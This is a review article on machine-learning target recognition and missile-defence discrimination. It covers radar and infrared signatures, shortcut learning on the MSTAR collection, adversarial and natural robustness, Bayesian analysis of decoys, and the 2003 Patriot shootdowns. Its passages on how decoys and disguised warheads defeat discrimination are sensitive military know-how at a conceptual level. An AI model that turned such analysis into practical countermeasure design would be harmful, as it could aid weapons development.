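# Robust and explainable machine learning for missile defence and military sensing

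## What a military sensor classifier does and how it can fail

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that assigns a detected object to a class, such as a type of vehicle, ship or aircraft. The related task in missile defence is called discrimination, which means deciding which of the objects in view is the warhead and which are decoys or debris. For decades engineers wrote the rules for both tasks by hand, based on the physics of radar and heat radiation. During the 2010s they began to train neural networks on labelled examples, and these networks now reach about 99% accuracy on the best-known public test set. They do much worse when the surroundings or the viewing angle change, or when somebody alters the input to fool them. Researchers working on robustness measure that loss and try to reduce it, while those working on explainability try to find out which parts of a signal produced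 a given output. Both fields developed their methods mainly on photographs, and researchers have had to adapt them to radar and infrared. Governments keep the performance of fielded systems secret, so most of the results that outsiders can check come from public or simulated data.

### From echo to decision

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the usual processing chain for radar images to a design that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. A fast pre-screening pass discards the parts of a large scene that clearly hold no target. A slower pass then rejects natural clutter that resembles a target in the remaining regions. (Radar engineers call this step discrimination, though the word means something different in missile defence.) Only regions that survive both passes reach the classifier, so even a good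 classifier cannot label a target that an earlier pass discarded. *Joint Infrared Target Recognition and Segmentation Using a Shape Manifold-Aware Level Set* describes similar steps for infrared systems, from detection to tracking and recognition.

For missile defence, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, describe the later steps in detail. They simulated a missile and the objects it releases in midcourse, the long unpowered stretch of flight, with five radars observing from 540 to 820 seconds after launch. Software summarises each radar's echoes as a list of features, such as the average strength of the echo, how much it varies, and the apparent length of the object. A classifier turns the list into a probability for each class.

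Wei and colleagues then give the answer "unknown" a weight of one minus the highest class probability, and rescale all the weights to sum to one. Suppose one radar's classifier returns 0.7 for warhead, 0.2 for decoy and 0.1 for debris. "Unknown" gets 0.3, and dividing by 1.3 gives weights of 0.54 for warhead, 0.15 for decoy, 0.08 for debris and 0.23 for "unknown". A fusion step combines the radars' results, and counts a radar more heavily if its classifier did well on similar training cases and if the other radars support its answer. The fusion step therefore takes each classifier's doubt into account, but that doubt is calculated from the classifier's own scores. If a classifier returns 0.99 for the wrong class, "unknown" gets a weight of only about 0.01.

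A classifier may have less data in a real engagement. A radar may provide only 10 to 20 measurements while the rocket engines are still burning, according to *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle*.

The label and its confidence then go to an operator, who can ask for another look, or to a fire-control system, which helps select the object to engage. Before that, software may discard every detection whose confidence falls below a set threshold, as happens in the detectors for ordinary images that *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes. A low score can therefore remove an object from the output.

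### What the sensors deliver

The pattern an object produces in a sensor is its signature. Four kinds of data recur in this research.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image. A vehicle appears as a group of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where it blocks the beam. It is surrounded by clutter, which is echoes from soil and vegetation. A small change in the radar's direction from the vehicle, or in its depression angle (how steeply the beam points down), can change which parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly. The standard public collection, MSTAR, contains 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles.

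A high-resolution range profile is a one-dimensional row of numbers running from the near end of an object to the far end. The radar produces each number by adding up all the echoes that arrive from the same distance. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, point out that different objects can produce similar profiles from some directions. In their tests, giving the classifier the viewing angle as an extra input raised accuracy by about 7% on average.

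Objects that spin, wobble or tumble also shift the frequency of the echo, by amounts that vary with the motion of each part. Radar engineers call the resulting pattern a micro-Doppler signature and hope to use it to tell a spin-stabilised warhead from the objects flying beside it. How much the signatures differ depends partly on how researchers assume decoys move. *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* treats decoys as tumbling like debris, while Wei and colleagues simulated decoys that wobble like warheads but at a larger angle. The task is presumably easier if decoys tumble.

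An infrared sensor measures heat radiation. *Estimating Shape and Micro-Motion Parameter of Rotationally Symmetric Space Objects* notes that at a range of, say, 100 km, even a fairly large object occupies only a single pixel. The classifier therefore has no picture to work with and uses the object's signature, the brightness of that pixel over time, which rises and falls as the object turns. In *Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated 80-second recordings of such signatures for cones, cylinders and prisms, but did not model the detector.

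### Accuracy and robustness

Nobody tells a learned classifier what a tank looks like. Training starts from *n* labelled examples, each a signature *x*ᵢ with its correct class *y*ᵢ, and from a function *f* with many adjustable numbers. An optimisation routine changes those numbers to reduce the average loss

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *L* is large when the output is far from the correct class. Nothing in this formula refers to the vehicle. Any feature of the data that lowers the average will do.

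Engineers then test the classifier on examples they held back from training. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) explain in *Machine Learning Robustness* that this test assumes the held-back and training examples come from the same distribution, meaning roughly the same mix of objects, places and sensor settings. The test doesn't show how well the classifier will perform on data from a different distribution. With radar images, it can overstate accuracy even within the same distribution, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set.

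*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how well a classifier works in places it was not trained on. Shaya trained a network on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types standing on sandstone and bare soil. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-back images from the same places and 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Guessing among 40 types would give 2.5%. The 96.8% is slightly inflated because Shaya also used those held-back images to choose which version of the network to keep, but that cannot explain a gap of 74 points. When Shaya blanked out everything beyond a square around the vehicle, in both training and testing, accuracy in the new places rose only to 30.8%. The wider background therefore explains part of the loss, and the rest presumably comes from the ground left inside the square or from changes in the vehicle's own radar signature.

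Robustness describes how well a classifier's accuracy on one set of data holds up under a change, so it can be measured only once the change is specified. Ben Braiek and Khomh call a classifier robust if changes within a specified range do not push its performance below a tolerated level. For a sensor, that range should cover the operating conditions under which people will use the classifier: the settings, geometry, surroundings and target variants. A simple robustness score is the accuracy on changed data divided by the accuracy on the original data, which is 0.24 for Shaya's network.

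Natural robustness means staying accurate when conditions change without anyone trying to deceive the classifier. Wang and colleagues trained their infrared classifier on clean recordings and then added random noise to the test recordings. With noise at a tenth of the signal's power, accuracy fell from 86% to 69%.

Adversarial robustness means staying accurate when somebody deliberately alters inputs to cause errors. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) tested a network that recognises six human activities from radar recordings against both time shifts and adversarial examples. When they shifted each recording in time by the worst amount within a small range, accuracy dropped from 86% to 76%. Then they added faint alterations computed to mislead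 that particular network, and it got every recording wrong.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes (SAR) | 96.8% | 22.8% | 0.24 | Shaya |
| Added noise (infrared, simulated) | 86% | 69% | 0.80 | Wang and colleagues |
| Small time shifts (micro-Doppler) | 86% | 76% | 0.88 | Czerkawski and colleagues |
| Adversarial examples (micro-Doppler) | 86% | 0% | 0 | Czerkawski and colleagues |

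The ratios can't be used to rank the classifiers, because the tasks differ and there is no common scale for comparing noise with a change of scene. The two micro-Doppler rows can be compared directly because they concern the same network and recordings. Czerkawski and colleagues could infer nothing about deliberate alterations from a good result on small time shifts.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data the classifier was trained on, such as an eleventh type of vehicle for a network that knows ten. Software can try to flag such inputs by giving every input an uncertainty score. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) evaluates these scores with AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as more uncertain than a random familiar one. A high AUROC is weak evidence that the classifier's labels are right. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution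 data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, several of whom work at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, compared detection performance with labelling accuracy on simulated and measured SAR images. They concluded that out-of-distribution detection cannot stand in for measured accuracy.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it attaches 90% confidence to each of a thousand labels, about 900 of them should be correct. Czerkawski and colleagues took a recording of somebody picking up an object and shifted its frequencies, as if the person were also moving towards or away from the radar. Both of their networks then labelled it "walking" with very high confidence. Measuring calibration takes many recordings, but a classifier that often made such confident errors would be badly calibrated.

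A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Shaya describes a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing made such maps for a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR. For six of the ten vehicles, the network relied on the clutter around the vehicle.

### Four failures

Those maps exposed a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the target. Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still classified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces the effect partly to the brightness of the target relative to the ground, which differs between vehicle types in the same way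 in training and test images. The paper also calculates how much the target, shadow and clutter each contributed to the correct answer. Clutter contributed between 27% and 50%, depending on the network.

A classifier can also learn a shortcut from information outside the picture, such as the viewing angle. In one of the ship collections that Brient and colleagues used, the range of viewing angles differed from ship to ship. Classifiers that received sequences of profiles reached at most 65% without the angle and about 94 to 96% with it, even though many of the ships had nearly the same dimensions. Brient and colleagues suspect that the pattern of angles itself helped to identify the ships.

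Deliberate deception can aim to cause different kinds of error. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), written for a US defence working group, separates attacks that make something harmful pass as harmless from attacks that cause false alarms until the defender stops getting useful answers. It also describes attacks that cause a chosen error to set off a particular reaction, which matters for weapons. Its examples come mostly from computer networks, where an attacker can often edit the input directly. An opponent facing a radar usually has to change the object, its surroundings or the radio environment instead. Anything added or changed to deceive the radar is a countermeasure. A result like the 0% of Czerkawski and colleagues therefore shows a weakness in the neural network, but not whether anyone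 could exploit it from outside.

Unfamiliar objects and conditions cause errors even without an opponent. According to *FindMeIfYouCan*, a detector that encounters an unknown object can either give it a known label with confidence above the threshold or omit it from the output. Shaya demonstrated the first error with familiar vehicles seen from an unfamiliar angle. The network was trained on images of 40 vehicle types at 15° depression and, for thirty of those types, also on images at 60°, the angle used in the test. It correctly identified the other ten types 9.0% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the thirty. Accuracy had been 22.4% when no type had training images at 60°, so adding those images for thirty types made the network worse at recognising the other ten. Accuracy on the thirty was 68.6%, and a user who checked only those would have had little reason to suspect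 the errors on the other ten.

Overconfidence makes the other failures harder to catch. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that neural networks in general are often overconfident on data that differ from their training data. Shaya calls the errors at 60° confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels and reported no confidence scores. It is reasonable to guess that the classifier was overconfident about those vehicles, but that guess can't be used to set a confidence threshold.

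### What makes military sensing unusual

Real examples are scarce. Zhou and colleagues report that measured SAR images cost far more to collect than photographs and usually need experts to label them. MSTAR has 14,557 images, and one public set of aircraft images has 144. Signatures also vary with the sensor and the surroundings, so images collected for one radar may not work for another. Simulation can produce images in large numbers. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a simulator that produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. However, classifiers trained on simulated signatures lose accuracy when engineers apply them to real ones, a problem called the synthetic-to-measured gap.

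Secrecy further limits the evidence, because outside researchers work with stand-ins such as civilian vehicles, merchant ships, people in front of a radar and simulated cones. Even for MSTAR, which the US military released, Shaya notes that the details of the data collection that might explain the background shortcut are not public.

An opponent can also influence the conditions a classifier faces, whereas an ordinary test averages over whatever the test set contains. In Shaya's 60° experiment, the average of 9.0% covered runs from 2.7% to 13.1%, and most of that spread came from which ten vehicles were missing. An opponent who knew the gaps would send the vehicles at the bottom of that range. The worst case therefore matters more than the average against such an opponent, but few public tests measure it.

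Some errors also do far more harm than others. Shipp and colleagues ask when a percentage is the right measure of risk and when a single rare catastrophe is. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a warhead, *M* the loss from letting a warhead through and *F* the loss from wasting an interceptor. Engaging has the lower expected loss when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed warhead is a hundred times as bad as a wasted interceptor, the threshold is about 1%. Calibration at very low probabilities then matters most. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.5% to each object in a group, but 5% of them are warheads. The defence would engage none of them, and the overall accuracy figure might hardly change. Interceptors also run out, so *F* rises with every shot, and the simple rule fails against a large number of decoys. With ground vehicles, a false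 alarm can be the worse error, because mistaking a civilian truck for a tank may lead to an attack on it. The threshold for firing should then be close to 100%.

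## Before neural networks: decoys, templates and test conditions up to 2013

Recognition software from before neural networks also made errors when conditions differed from what its engineers had expected. In 2003, such errors contributed to the deaths of three allied aircrew.

### Why light decoys keep up with heavy warheads

In midcourse, a long-range missile coasts above the atmosphere. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), the unclassified summary of a study by independent scientists who advise the US government, lists the objects that may coast together in this phase. They include empty fuel tanks, spent booster stages, the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads, and possibly decoys. The defence therefore has to distinguish between several objects even if the attacker packs no decoys.

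Gravity pulls an object of mass *m* with a force of *GMm*/*r*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass of the Earth and *r* is the distance from its centre. Dividing by *m* gives an acceleration of *GM*/*r*², so the object's own mass makes no difference. If a missile releases a light balloon and a heavy warhead at almost the same velocity, they follow almost the same path. Air would separate them, because drag slows an object at a rate of

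*ρv*²*CA*/(2*m*),

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *A* the frontal area and *C* a number that depends on the shape. A decoy with the shape and size of a warhead but a hundredth of its mass slows down a hundred times as quickly. In midcourse *ρ* is practically zero and this difference disappears. It comes back when the objects fall into the atmosphere, but by then the defence has little time left. JASON left that last phase out of its study because discrimination matters less there.

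No sensor can weigh an object in midcourse, so engineers look for other properties associated with warheads, such as echo strength, apparent length and wobble. Infrared brightness depends on the object's temperature, surface area and surface material. Temperature changes also give some indication of mass, because a thin, light object warms in sunlight and cools in the Earth's shadow faster than a heavy one. The United States built the MSX satellite largely to collect such measurements. Its instruments covered wavelengths from the far ultraviolet to the very-long-wave infrared (Stair, 1996).

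An attacker can alter most of these properties without making the warhead less destructive. The attacker can make decoys look like warheads, or make the warhead look like a decoy. The second option doesn't require an accurate copy of a warhead, only a group of objects that look alike. JASON also counts manoeuvring re-entry vehicles as a countermeasure, and describes the simplest countermeasure as launching enough missiles at one time and place to overwhelm the defence. Some countermeasures are accidental. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles tended to break up on re-entry, and the debris and wobbling flight made them harder targets for the Patriot missile defence system.

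### One warhead among ten objects

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a countermeasure costs the defence. Suppose there are ten objects in view and one is a warhead, so the odds that any particular object is the warhead are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 80% of warheads show some feature, such as a certain kind of wobble, but only 4% of decoys do. The feature is 20 times likelier for a warhead, a number statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The rule is

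odds after the measurement = odds before × likelihood ratio.

For an object that shows the feature, the odds become 20/9, or 2.22, which is a probability of 2.22/3.22 = 0.69.

If the attacker improves the decoys until 40% of them show the feature, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, the odds to 2/9 and the probability to 0.18. A classifier that still assumes a ratio of 20 continues to report 0.69, although fewer than one in five of the objects with that score are warheads. Disguising the warhead can also cut the ratio to 2, as the last row of this table shows.

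| Situation | Warheads with the feature | Decoys with the feature | True probability if the feature is present | True probability if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 80% | 4% | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Better decoys | 80% | 40% | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Disguised warhead | 8% | 4% | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The classifier outputs the first row's probabilities in all three situations. With better decoys, about four objects show the feature on average, and the classifier gives each of them 0.69. Those probabilities add up to nearly three, so a defender who knew there was only one warhead could notice that something was wrong. There is no such clue when the warhead is disguised. It lacks the feature 92% of the time, and the classifier then gives it a probability of 0.02, so a defence that engages only objects scored above 0.05 would let it through.

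Adding a second feature helps if it provides independent evidence. Two independent features with a ratio of 20 each give a combined ratio of 400 and a probability of 0.98. But if a single countermeasure cuts both ratios to 2, the true probability falls to 0.31 while the classifier still outputs 0.98. Extra sensors give little protection against a countermeasure that changes what all of them measure.

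### What JASON concluded

Congress required the JASON study in the defence authorisation act for 2010, and the Missile Defense Agency, which develops US missile defences, gave the scientists full access to its information. They examined two systems that hit warheads in midcourse, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense and the ship-based Aegis. They generally thought that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise can in principle field countermeasures that the defence cannot handle at a reasonable extra cost. They therefore thought the defence should try to make countermeasures difficult, expensive and unreliable, in the hope of deterring attackers.

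This was a statement of principle. In its formal findings, JASON was less certain about practice, concluding that much remained to be learned about how feasible and effective countermeasures are. The agency had a good recent record of hitting test warheads, but often in conditions that did not challenge discrimination. A high hit rate in such tests is evidence of good guidance but provides little evidence that the system could choose the right object. JASON judged the technology behind Aegis sound against older threats, but warned that newer ones, such as raids with several missiles, were rapidly replacing them.

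The way the agency had tested its systems was part of the problem. It was exempt from some of the usual Pentagon rules on buying and testing weapons, so it ran flight tests to meet schedules, and it could not easily repeat a test that failed. In 2006 a team of outside scientists challenged the agency's theory of discrimination and overturned several long-held assumptions. According to JASON, the agency accepted the criticism and started new programmes at once, but it already had expensive hardware in place and contracts that supported the old approach. JASON warned that the agency might struggle to keep pace with opponents developing decoys.

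JASON's main recommendation was that an independent agency design countermeasures, simulate them against the national defence and, where it seemed worthwhile, build them and fly them in intercept tests. JASON also wanted a separate group of statisticians to analyse engagements, including raids, while allowing for uncertainty about the threat. In the Bayes example, that would mean calculating the result for a range of likelihood ratios instead of relying on the figure of 20.

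Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. When the Pentagon released the summary in 2016, it withheld 89 pages in full. The public test record provides some support. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, pointed out that the ground-based system failed both of its flight tests in 2010 and had gone more than three years without a successful intercept. It added that none of the tests had required the interceptor to find its target among debris or countermeasures designed to defeat it.

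### Templates and models

Engineers working on ground targets faced a similar problem, since a tank's radar signature also changes with the circumstances. Their first approach was to store examples. Software compares a new radar image with a library of reference images, called templates, that show each vehicle from many directions. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, describe a system of this type that sent its reports to human image analysts. It sharpened the image of each candidate target and compared it with the templates by mean squared error. In its basic form, for an image *x* and a template *t* with *N* pixels each, the error is

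(1/*N*) Σ (*x*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)²,

and the software picks the vehicle whose template gives the smallest value. An engineer who wants to know why it chose "tank" can look up the winning template and see where it differs from the image.

A template-based classifier picks the template with the smallest error, even when none of them fits. Verbout (1993), in *Improving a Template-Based Classifier in a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, states the assumption that every input belongs to exactly one category from a fixed set, such as tank, truck or gun. Yet the same system relied on its classifier to reject man-made clutter, meaning artificial objects that are not targets. A designer can reject any input whose error exceeds a limit, but must choose that limit, and a strict one also rejects real tanks that look unusual.

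Libraries also grow quickly. If engineers want a template for every 5° of direction, ten vehicles need 720 templates. Covering five depression angles and 20 turret positions as well takes 72,000, and somebody has to measure a real vehicle in each of those states.

Model-based recognition replaces the stored examples with calculation. The software guesses the vehicle, its direction and its configuration, uses a physical model to predict the radar image, and compares the prediction with the measurement. It can then change the guess and try again. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, argue that such a system can handle a wide range of targets and situations without retraining, whereas one built on measured examples is restricted to the situations in its library. This is an argument about design, and the advantage depends on accurate predictions. If the model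 leaves out a fuel drum, the prediction will be wrong for every vehicle that carries one. Researchers who train neural networks on simulated signatures have since had the same difficulty, known as the synthetic-to-measured gap.

### MSTAR's standard and extended operating conditions

MSTAR was a US research programme of the 1990s that aimed to advance model-based recognition, but it is now better known for the images it produced. Its airborne radar worked in the X-band, at wavelengths of about 3 cm, with a bandwidth of about 600 MHz (Masarik, 2022). A radar's bandwidth *B* limits how finely it can separate echoes by distance. The limit is *c*/(2*B*), where *c* is the speed of light, so this radar's limit is 25 cm. The pixels are about 30 cm apart, so a tank seven metres long spans roughly 23 of them.

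Small changes of angle matter so much because the wavelength is short. Two reflecting parts of a vehicle may lie 15 cm apart across the radar's line of sight and fall within one pixel. If the vehicle turns by about 3°, the difference between their two-way paths changes by half a wavelength, so echoes that had reinforced each other now cancel and the pixel goes from bright to dark.

The programme's researchers divided their tests according to how far the conditions departed from the reference data. Standard operating conditions stay close to it. In the usual public version of that test, a classifier learns from images at a depression angle of 17° and then has to recognise the same vehicles at 15°. Extended operating conditions are meant to reflect a battlefield. Keydel and colleagues list the following variations, on top of views from all directions and a range of depression angles:

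- squint angle, which is how far forwards or backwards the radar looks from its flight path
- articulation, such as a turned turret or a raised gun, and configuration, such as added equipment
- obscuration, either because something blocks the beam or because of layover, in which the image of a tall object such as a tree falls on top of a vehicle in front of it
- differences between individual vehicles of the same type

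They illustrated the effect of each on the signature with synthetic images, and described the effects as potentially profound.

This was an early and explicit test of natural robustness. It named the changes in advance, so a developer could say which of them a system had handled. Ross and Mossing (1999) report that the programme had also come to understand the need for independent evaluation, because developers who know the test images will adjust their software to them, often without meaning to. They also report that it had developed ways to assess extensibility and scalability, roughly how well a system copes as the conditions and the list of targets grow.

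The extended conditions are a limited measure of robustness because they cover only the variations that somebody thought of and leave out an opponent who adapts. Shaya's blank-centre experiment shows that the collection also contains unplanned regularities in the ground. Zhou and colleagues keep articulation and occlusion in their account of robustness and add adversarial perturbations and electronic jamming. Researchers who applied neural networks to MSTAR from 2014 mostly reported the standard test first, and high scores on it are weak evidence of performance under the extended conditions.

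### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. Its crews in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Engineers had written Patriot's classification rules by hand, so investigators could identify fairly precisely what went wrong in the first shootdown.

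On 22 March a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them when it began its descent. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no reply and fired.

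The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, and that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the engagement. US Central Command put more weight on this fault, and its officials attribute the misidentification to the transponder in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both investigations found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules.

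The two explanations are compatible, because the software treated silence as evidence of a missile. The strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. If missiles never reply, silence has a likelihood ratio of 100 when 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, but only 5 when 20% do. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly in Iraq and had already done so in many training exercises. The commanders therefore had reason to know that silence was weaker evidence than the rule implied.

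The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them mainly to recognise generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. The crew also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.

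The second loss came on 2 April, when Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. On this account, the operators treated the reports as independent evidence when they were not. Agreement between two radars is good evidence that something is there, but if both batteries use the same rules to identify it, the second report adds little about what it is.

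Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley writes that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. After the Tornado's loss, batteries had kept their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the software was in automatic mode and fired as soon as one became available. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. This is a personal account written long after the event, and it conflicts with the official one over whether anyone ordered a launch, but it offers a reason for the false track, which Central Command's summary did not explain.

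Missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the radar data for a track would be 1,000 times more likely if it were a missile than if it were an aircraft. With starting odds of 9 to 41,000, the probability that it is a missile is only about 18%. Sortie counts are a crude substitute for counts of radar tracks, and a real ballistic trajectory may be far more distinctive than that, but the example shows how strong the evidence had to be before it was safe for the software to fire automatically. The board also noted that, with about 60 Patriot units deployed, there may have been millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could happen.

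Patriot's friendly-fire record can look excellent or alarming, depending on the denominator. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, a rate of 0.005%, but by Hawley's count two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Patriot worked well against missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine intercepts successful and the ninth probably successful.

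Hawley traces the crews' trust to the system's history. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for fighting a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works lower down, among many more ambiguous objects. Its first users had instructions not to use automatic mode, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on it, while giving operators less training. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, rather than waiting for authorisation as it does in semi-automatic mode. To stop it in time, the operator must have stayed alert through many uneventful hours and must understand the software well enough to doubt it.

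The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks call for automation, but recommended more operator control in a war like this one, with its mixed traffic. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists among the improvements satellite radios and software that better identified and classified airborne objects. Instructors also began teaching crews how to question a classification. But Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in Army tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators faced a situation they had never trained for.

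## Neural networks on radar images, from 2014: high scores and shortcuts

Unlike Patriot's software, a neural network has no written rules that an investigator could check. Researchers who trained networks on MSTAR therefore judged them mainly by their test scores, which were very high. Later experiments showed that those scores depended partly on the ground around the vehicles.

### From designed features to learned ones

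Until the 2010s, researchers designed the features by hand. Zhou and colleagues describe several kinds, including physical parameters for a vehicle's strong reflectors and statistics of the image's texture. A general-purpose classifier then learned to use these features to distinguish vehicle types. Complications often required more design work. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes some systems with a separate component that estimated which way the vehicle was facing.

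A convolutional neural network learns its features from the pixels. Its basic element is a filter, a small grid of weights *w* that slides across the image *x*. At each position (*i*, *j*) it outputs

Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) · *x*(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*),

where the sum runs over the cells (*a*, *b*) of the grid. The output is large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The same weights apply everywhere in the image, and nothing in the design distinguishes a pattern on a turret from a pattern in the grass.

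Neural networks for ATR date back to the 1990s but became popular only with convolutional networks in the 2010s, according to Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, credit Chen and colleagues (2016) and Ding and colleagues (2016) with the pioneering work on radar images. Chen and colleagues had few images to train their network, A-ConvNet, so they made more by cropping. An 88 × 88 pixel window fits into a 128 × 128 pixel image in 41 × 41 = 1,681 positions, so one radar image yields 1,681 slightly different training images. *Deep Learning for Target Classification from SAR Imagery* (2017) trained a network with and without random crops to test how cropping affected accuracy on off-centre vehicles. In Belloni and colleagues'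 tests, random shifts raised accuracy from 95.5% to 98.2%.

| Year | Network | Test | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Convolutional network | Standard, ten types | 97.6% | Heiligers and Huizing |
| 2021 | Adapted AlexNet | Standard, ten types | 98.2% | Belloni and colleagues |
| 2023 | A-ConvNet | Standard, ten types | 98.4% | Dong and colleagues |
| 2023 | VGG16 | Standard, ten types | 92.8% | Dong and colleagues |
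| 2023 | VGG16 | Extended: 30° depression, four types | 96.4% | Dong and colleagues |
| 2023 | VGG16 | Extended: other T-72 tanks, four types | 90.9% | Dong and colleagues |
| 2026 | ConvNeXt-Small | Standard, ten types | 99.1% | Shaya |

The training and test images show the same individual vehicles, at depression angles only 2° apart. Researchers still had reasons to take such scores as success, because the network had not seen the test images and everybody used the same collection, so results could be compared. But small differences between scores mean little. A-ConvNet reached 95.7% when Li and colleagues trained it, 98.4% for Dong and colleagues, and 97.9% for Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*.

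The extended tests were easier than they sound. Only four vehicle types have images at 30° depression, so VGG16 had only four labels to choose from, and it scored higher than on the standard test. In the test on other T-72 tanks, every image showed a T-72, so a network that always answered "T-72" would have scored 100%. VGG16's accuracy on the five tanks ranged from 79.7% to 95.6%. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compared methods under both sets of conditions and pointed out weaknesses in MSTAR itself.

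### Classifying vehicles without the vehicle

Radar researchers knew of the main weakness about ten years before convolutional networks became dominant. Shaya cites work from 2004 and 2005 by Schumacher and colleagues, who found that several older recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter shared by the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating such results to real conditions.

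The common clutter came from how the programme collected its images. According to Peng and colleagues, the images of one vehicle type often all have the same background. The sites were all flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the echo. A network can therefore learn to associate a vehicle with the grass it stood on, and the association still holds in the test images. Peng and colleagues compare this to training a network on photographs of tanks on gravel and trucks on a meadow, after which it may classify any vehicle on gravel as a tank.

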